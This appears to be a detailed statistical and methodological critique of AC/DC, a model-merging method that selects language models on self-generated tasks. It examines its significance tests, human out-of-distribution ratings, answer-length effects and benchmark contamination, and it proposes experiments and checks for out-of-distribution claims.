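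The bootstrap can also produce tiny p-values from very little data. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the Qwen3 task force beat its control by 0.16, 1.54 and 4.03 points. All three differences are positive, so every resample has a positive average and the p-value is below 0.0001. It would be the same if each lead were only a thousandth of a point. If AC/DC and the control were equally good, AC/DC would win all three comparisons one time in eight. The researchers' paired t-test on the same three numbers gives a p-value of 0.16.

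Rescaling changes how much each benchmark counts. GPQA scores range from 0% to about 17%, while Minerva scores range from 23% to 95%, so a one-point lead on GPQA counts about four times as much as one on Minerva. The published percentages imply that the open-ended GPQA has only 298 questions, so Qwen3's 4.03-point lead is a difference of 12 questions.

Only the two Qwen2.5 runs with all four seed tasks show how much results vary between runs. With eight models, the standard deviation averaged 1.8 points per benchmark, and the Minerva scores differed by 7.1 points. These differences partly cancel when averaged over benchmarks, but the leads for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are only 0.6 and 1.5 points.

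If results are normally distributed, two runs give a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation that extends from less than half the measured value to about 32 times it. The researchers call the variation acceptable for an evolutionary method and point to their bootstrap, but that accounts only for variance across benchmarks. *Adapter Thickets* reports a mean and standard deviation over three seeds for the base model and each trained method. Three seeds are still few, but they let readers see which differences are smaller than the noise.

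### An experiment that changes only the tasks

No published comparison yet isolates the effect of choosing models by their performance on self-generated tasks instead of benchmark questions. An experiment to isolate it would start with a single pool of 80 models. AC/DC's own pool would favour the synthetic tasks, because AC/DC used those tasks to select which models survived. A neutral pool could be random merges and mutations of the seed models, with only the gibberish filter to remove broken ones.

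The researchers would then prepare 1,000 synthetic tasks from newly written seeds and 1,000 benchmark questions, for example from the training sets of GSM8K, MBPP and MMLU. Every model would attempt both collections under the same answer limit. The researchers would use the same rule to select the eight models with the highest coverage of each collection. They would also draw 1,000 random sets for comparison.

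They would grade the sets on new questions from the same three benchmarks and on other benchmarks that had no part in either selection. The results might look like this, with all numbers invented:

| Tasks used for selection | Benchmark questions used for selection | New questions, same benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 78.0 | 74.0 | 60.0 |
| Synthetic tasks | 72.6 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
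| None (random sets) | 71.1 | 71.0 | 59.5 |

The top row shows how much scores are inflated when models are graded on the questions used to choose them. The set selected on benchmarks scores 78.0% on those questions and 74.0% on new ones, an inflation of about 4 points. It still beats the synthetic selection by 1.5 points on new questions from the same benchmarks, but the synthetic selection leads by 1.2 points on the other benchmarks. In this example, a developer who cares about GSM8K-style problems would do better to select on GSM8K questions, and one who wants broader ability would do better to select on the synthetic tasks.

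Researchers could not trust a difference of 1.2 points from a single pool. If they repeated the experiment with ten separately generated pools and the difference had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between pools, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.1 to 2.3 points. With two pools and the same standard deviation, it would run from about −12 to +15. Making 800 merges for ten pools would take about 640 GPU hours at AC/DC's average GPU time per merge, twice as many as one AC/DC run. The larger tests would take additional time.

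Dai and colleagues could try a less demanding version with the pools they already have. They would choose one task force on the archive and another on an equal number of benchmark questions, then grade both on questions that neither selection used. Because the pools would favour the archive, a higher score for the task force chosen on it would be hard to interpret. But if the one chosen on benchmark questions scored higher, that would be strong evidence against selecting on the archive.

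The neutral-pool experiment tests only the final selection. To test the search as well, researchers would run AC/DC twice from the same seed models, once with synthetic tasks and once with benchmark questions added in batches of the same size. Both versions would need the same number of merges, the same survival rule and the same way of choosing the final eight. Each pair of runs would take about 650 GPU hours. Several pairs would probably be needed, given the variation between the two Qwen2.5 runs.

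Synthetic tasks would be useful even if they only matched public benchmarks at selecting models. If the models chosen by each method scored 60% on the other benchmarks, a developer could select on synthetic tasks without losing any general ability, and would still have GSM8K, MBPP and MMLU available as tests.

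## Judging whether generalisation was out of distribution

A high score on a held-out benchmark shows that a model selected on one set of tasks also does well on another. To call this out-of-distribution generalisation, a developer also has to state a reference set and show that the benchmark differs in kind from it.

### Three reference sets

AC/DC has at least three possible reference sets, and each affected the models in a different way.

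| Reference set | What it affected | Are the eight benchmarks new to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic archive | Which models survived and joined the task force | Partly, since some seed tasks come from benchmark training sets |
| Seed models' fine-tuning data | The specialists' skills in mathematics and programming | Not always, since DeepSeek's mathematics model trained on GSM8K and MATH problems |
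| Base models' pretraining data | Most of what every model in a run knows | Probably not for the older benchmarks |

Dai and colleagues describe the benchmarks as out of distribution relative to the synthetic tasks when they introduce their results. The synthetic tasks are the right reference set for a claim about selection, because the archive determined which models they kept. But a reader could easily take "out of distribution" to mean that the models solved problems unlike anything in their training data. That claim about pretraining is much harder to defend, because six of the eight benchmarks were public by 2022 and the base models' technical reports date from 2024 and 2025.

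An old benchmark can also be familiar to a model that never saw word-for-word copies of its problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem in different words or code. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training sets of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The filters that developers normally use against contamination missed nearly all of the duplicates, and the best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

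Outsiders cannot repeat this search for Qwen or DeepSeek, because their pretraining data is not public. But MBPP consists of short, common exercises, so those models have probably seen equivalent exercises too.

This familiarity is less of a problem for the claim about selection, because contamination in pretraining should help the task force and the control baseline about equally. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that AC/DC mainly recombines skills and does not teach the models new facts. Archive results could therefore be a good guide to choosing models even if none of the benchmark questions were new to the models.

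### The human study

The main evidence that the archive differs from the benchmarks is a study in which three expert reviewers rated a mixture of synthetic and benchmark tasks without knowing which were which. For each task, they saw the three most similar benchmark tasks and judged whether the task was correct, out of distribution and creative. They rated 68.9% of the synthetic tasks as out of distribution, compared with 10.2% of the benchmark tasks.

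Dai and colleagues give the number of synthetic tasks as 47 in one place and 45 in another, but the percentages fit 45. The reviewers rated 31 of these as out of distribution and the other 14 (31%) as similar to the benchmarks. With so small a sample, the true share of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. In the Qwen2.5 archive of 1,094 tasks, 31% would be about 340. The researchers expected some overlap because basic mathematics and programming tasks tend to look alike.

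A larger problem is that the study compared the tasks in the wrong direction. The reviewers started from a synthetic task and looked at similar benchmark tasks, but the claim is that the benchmarks are unlike the archive. Suppose an archive has 700 tasks about law and poetry and 300 about school arithmetic. Reviewers would rate 70% of it as unlike any benchmark, yet every GSM8K question would closely resemble some of the other 300 tasks. To test the claim, reviewers would have to start from a benchmark question and look at the three most similar archive tasks.

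The low OOD rate for benchmark tasks is also less informative than it looks. A GSM8K problem would usually have appeared next to other GSM8K problems, so the reviewers only had to recognise an obvious match. The few benchmark tasks they rated OOD all came from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and the researchers attributed this to the questions' difficulty. But a difficult question, such as one in graduate-level physics, may look new to a reviewer even when the model has already seen several versions of it.

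The reviewers' instructions also mixed two reference sets, since the key question was whether a task would be likely to appear "in existing AI benchmarks or training data". A reviewer can compare a task with three benchmark questions, but cannot know what is in the pretraining data.

### Equal rates are not agreement

Dai and colleagues report strong agreement between the reviewers on the OOD ratings, based on a chi-square test with a p-value of 0.57. But that test only compares how often each reviewer used the OOD label, and reviewers can use it equally often while disagreeing about which tasks deserve it.

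Suppose two reviewers rate the same ten tasks. Reviewer A labels tasks 1 to 7 as OOD, and reviewer B labels tasks 4 to 10. Both have a rate of 70%, so a chi-square test finds no difference between them, but they agree on only four tasks. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.4, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both reviewers had applied their labels at random, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore −0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

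Nobody can calculate kappa for the AC/DC study, because each task apparently had only one reviewer. The appendix lists 94 assessments of 94 tasks. The creativity ratings are also consistent with one reviewer per task. The reviewers' rates ranged from 21.4% to 69.2%, which matches three reviewers rating 3 of 14, 5 of 18 and 9 of 13 tasks as creative. These add up to the published total of 17 out of 45.

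With so few tasks per reviewer, the chi-square test would also miss most real differences. If one reviewer was inclined to call 60% of tasks OOD and another 80%, and each rated 15, the test would usually not detect the difference. The OOD figure may still be about right, but it depends on three people's individual judgement. Having two of them rate the same 45 tasks would have taken little extra time.

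### The gain on 31 unusual tasks

Dai and colleagues then compared Qwen2.5 models on the 31 synthetic tasks that the reviewers had rated as out of distribution. The three fittest merged models solved 77.4% of them on average, and the three seed models solved 53.8%. That is a relative gain of 44%, compared with 19% on the whole archive. The researchers concluded that merging is particularly valuable for such tasks.

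The 31 tasks came from the archive that had guided both the search and the choice of these three merged models, so they are part of the selection set. They may differ from the benchmarks, but they are by definition in distribution relative to the archive. The result shows that the merged models did well on unusual tasks that had helped to select them, but not whether they would do as well on unusual tasks from elsewhere.

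The sample is also small. The best merged model solved 25 of the 31 tasks and the best seed model solved 19. The average gain was 24 percentage points on these tasks and 10 on the whole archive, but the standard error of a single model's score on 31 tasks is about 8 points.

One task the researchers present as out of distribution states that all birds can fly, that everything that can fly has wings, and that penguins are birds that cannot fly. The model has to give the most consistent conclusion. A merged model passed by concluding that penguins have wings, while all three seed models failed. Because the statements contradict each other, more than one answer is defensible, and success depends partly on what the scoring code or judge accepts.

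A fairer test would use tasks written after the run. The scientist model could write 300 new tasks, and reviewers could sort them by how closely they resemble the benchmarks. If the merged models beat the seed models by more on the tasks least like the benchmarks, that would support the researchers' conclusion.

### Wider ability or shorter answers

Two sets of tasks can cover different subjects and still reward the same behaviour. In AC/DC, both sets may reward brevity, because models had 512 tokens for each answer during the search and 256 on the four open-ended benchmarks. A model that answers briefly has an advantage on both, even if it has no more knowledge than a model that reaches the limit before finishing its answer.

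Dai and colleagues describe a GPQA physics question on which most baseline answers were too long, while one of their merged models answered correctly within the limit.

They also ran the mathematics and programming benchmarks with two answer limits, the usual 2,048 tokens and a shorter one (they give 256 tokens as an example). The table shows how far the eight-model task forces led the control, in percentage points of coverage averaged over GSM8K, Minerva, HumanEval and MBPP.

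| Model family | Lead with the long limit | Lead with the short limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | −1.69 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.18 | +6.02 |
| Qwen3 | +1.41 | +2.06 |
| DeepSeek | +14.51 | +9.12 |

Across the three Qwen families, the average lead is −0.2 points with the long limit and 3.1 with the short one. GSM8K scores are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the other three benchmarks. On Minerva, for example, the Qwen2.5 task force led its control by 14 points with the short limit, but they scored the same with the long one. The search therefore seems to have improved the Qwen models' ability to answer concisely much more than their mathematical or programming ability.

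DeepSeek's lead, by contrast, shrinks under the short limit, so brevity cannot explain it, and the merged models probably did gain skills from the specialists. On MBPP, the short limit cut the DeepSeek task force's coverage from 76.6% to 47.4%, while the control's barely changed. The merged models apparently needed longer answers than the general model did.

The short limit also inflates the task forces' lead over larger models, which answered each question once. On the same four benchmarks, that lead averaged 12.8 points with the short limit and 7.1 with the long one.

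The published results do not include runs of the four open-ended benchmarks with a longer token limit. The eight-model task forces led the control on these benchmarks by only 0.6 points on average. Rerunning the benchmarks with 2,048 tokens would show whether any of that lead reflects broader knowledge. The researchers could also rescore the stored answers, counting only the questions that both the task force and the control finished within the limit, although this would leave out many of the harder ones.

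Brevity is useful to a developer who pays for every token. But the habit carried over from the archive to the benchmarks because both rewarded it, so it is poor evidence of generalisation to a different kind of task.

### Choosing models for unfamiliar data

Researchers in domain generalisation have studied the selection problem in a simpler form. They train a model on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on a kind it has not seen, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that some papers in the field did not explain how the researchers chose their settings, so those researchers might have used the test data to choose them. It argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing models, and that every such rule assumes something about how the test data relates to the training data.

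Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing a model. The first is to hold back part of each training domain and pick the model that does best on the held-back data, which assumes that the test data will be similar. The second is to leave out one training domain at a time, train on the rest and measure performance on the missing one, which assumes that the training and test domains belong to a wider family. The third is to choose by results on data from the test domain itself. They allowed each algorithm 20 evaluations on the test domain for comparison, but did not consider this a valid way to benchmark because it requires access to the supposedly unseen domain.

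The rule for choosing models can determine whether a method appears to work. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue to the answer. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reported that most of the gains from specialised methods on this dataset disappear when researchers stop using the test domain to choose models. In the original experiments, which trained 45,900 networks, ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the best specialised methods.

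Choosing a task force by archive coverage is like holding back part of the training domains. It works to the extent that the archive and the benchmarks reward the same things. Leaving out one domain at a time would better test whether the choice carries over to unfamiliar tasks, without using any benchmarks. Dai and colleagues grouped one archive into clusters, including legal arguments, historical writing, regular expressions and mathematical proofs. A developer could choose a task force using all the clusters but one, measure its coverage of the missing cluster, and repeat this for each cluster. If these task forces did no better than random sets on the missing clusters, there would be little reason to expect an advantage on a benchmark of a different kind. A stricter version would leave the cluster out of the whole search, but would need a new run for each cluster.

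### When familiar tests predict unfamiliar ones

Results on familiar data often predict results on new data very well. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted test sets. They rescaled the accuracies with the probit function, which converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve, and plotted one test set against the other. For many pairs of test sets, the models fell close to a straight line. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in scores on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the test. With a fit this close, a developer who picks the best model on the old test will nearly always get one of the best on the new test.

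The same researchers also found exceptions, such as Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals in which the model has to decide whether each image shows a tumour. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital. Scores on images from familiar hospitals would therefore be almost useless for choosing among those models.

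Researchers could find out which case AC/DC resembles by plotting archive scores against benchmark scores for all 80 or so saved models. The models are so alike that the plot might show no clear trend even if the archive is a reasonable guide. In the Qwen2 task force, fitness ranged only from 0.53 to 0.62. Adding the seed models and some unrelated models would widen the range and show whether the merged models do better or worse on the benchmarks than their archive scores predict. They would do worse if they had overfitted to the archive.

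Success on one unfamiliar test does not guarantee success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they measured accuracy on the dataset used for training and on seven others. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better everywhere, so the researchers removed this effect by predicting each unfamiliar score from the familiar one and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. They then checked whether these differences rose and fell together across datasets.

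The study found no consistent pattern in how results on different datasets were correlated. Two datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. One large model scored 86.0% on a dataset similar to its training data but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The study covers only one type of language task, but its results are a good reason to report each benchmark separately. For example, the DeepSeek task force gained 29 points over its control on Minerva but lost 6.6 on the open-ended MMLU. Averaging these results would hide that the improvement did not extend to general knowledge.

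### Tests that only look unfamiliar

People often misjudge what is unfamiliar to a model. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests for models that predict the properties of materials. Each test left a whole group out of the training data, such as every compound containing a certain chemical element. In one database, the best model explained over 95% of the variation on 85% of the tests that left out an element, even though these tests seem severe.

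The researchers examined how the models represented the materials and found that most test materials lay in regions the training data covered well, so the models were filling gaps between known examples. A training set without cubic crystals, for instance, still contains slightly distorted crystals that are almost cubic. The models did badly on the few tests where most materials lay outside the covered regions, and more training data or longer training helped little or made the results worse.

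The AC/DC reviewers relied on the same kind of human judgement. Their instructions gave applying game theory to music composition as an example of a creative task. Such a task would look unusual beside MMLU questions, but a model might solve it with the same skills it uses for ordinary game theory questions. Measuring how far the skills required by two tasks differ would provide better evidence than a person's sense of novelty.

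The materials study also shows that a model can fail on unfamiliar data and still be useful for ranking. One model's predictions for oxygen compounds were too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.9. Similarly, an archive could estimate benchmark scores poorly but still rank the language models roughly correctly.

### Five checks for a developer

A developer can test the claim of out-of-distribution generalisation in stages. At each stage, the most useful figure is the task force's lead over random sets from the same pool, because it shows whether choosing by archive results helped. Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions are.

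The first step is to search for near-copies, meaning pairs of tasks where learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if they share no wording. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find candidate pairs and a language model to judge them. The judge was necessary because even among the most similar pairs, 15% to 40% were not duplicates.

Suppose 300 of 2,000 benchmark questions have a near-copy in the archive, and the task force leads by 2 points overall. If its lead is 12 points on those 300 questions and 0.2 on the rest, that is evidence against out-of-distribution generalisation. Searching the pretraining data for near-copies as well requires a model whose pretraining data is public, such as Olmo 3. A developer could run AC/DC on three fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3.

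Next, the developer can plot the lead against distance from the archive by finding the nearest archive task for each benchmark question, sorting the questions into five groups by that distance and calculating the lead in each group. A lead that falls to zero in the most distant group would count against the claim. The groups have to be large. If the two sets of models differ on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the lead is about 1.6 points with 400 questions in a group and 0.7 with 2,000.

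A steady lead across the groups is weaker evidence, because the distances may reflect topic rather than skill. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on texts close to benchmark questions in embedding space but not duplicates of them, scores did not improve substantially. Topical closeness alone therefore does not make a question easy, so the developer should check a sample of the distances by hand.

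To check for memorised text, the developer rewords the benchmark questions with new names, numbers and settings, recalculates the answers and tests the same models again. If the models selected on self-generated tasks lose their lead on the new versions, they were probably relying on the original wording.

Keeping a lead on new questions in the same style as a benchmark does not by itself show out-of-distribution generalisation, because training on the benchmark's questions can also improve performance on those new questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the half left out of training, but did not improve on a related test of detective stories. They call this shallow generalisation, and it also appeared at a realistic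 level of contamination. With four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the left-out half was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without duplicates.

They therefore recommend reporting, alongside the main benchmark, a related one on which the model already scores well above chance. Their detective test did not meet this standard, since Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised HumanEval accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%, so a HumanEval gain from AC/DC is weak evidence of broad ability if its archive contains many tasks like those in MBPP.

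Benchmarks written after the models' training data ended are a better test of whether familiarity from pretraining explains the scores. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each programming-contest problem was published, so an evaluator can use only those that appeared after a model's cutoff. LiveBench regularly replaces questions and draws on recent competitions, papers and news. For AC/DC, the relevant date is the latest cutoff among the seed models and the scientist model. A specialist may have trained on newer data than its base model.

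A task force that leads on older problems but not on newer ones of similar difficulty would fail this check. A newly written problem may still repeat an old one, though, especially if it is simple. The easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. The near-copy search should therefore cover new questions too.

Finally, the developer can ask an outside evaluator to run a private test and report only the scores. This is particularly useful because detecting contamination is unreliable. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which found that no detection method works consistently. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, therefore keep one hidden set for testing such models and another for contest entries that run without internet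 access. AC/DC's models have downloadable weights, so an evaluator could run them on its own machines without showing anyone the questions.

If a lead on public benchmarks disappears on private questions of the same type and difficulty, the public result probably depended on familiarity with the benchmarks. Matching the difficulty is essential. SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, includes problems from companies' unpublished code. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older test. But its tasks are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith point out, so the difference does not measure contamination.

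A private test can still consist mostly of familiar material. Secret arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K would guard against memorised answers, but they would still resemble the arithmetic in AC/DC's archive. To support a claim about unfamiliar tasks, the evaluator should include subjects and question formats that have few close matches in the archive, and should allow answers long enough that the result does not depend on how brief a model is.
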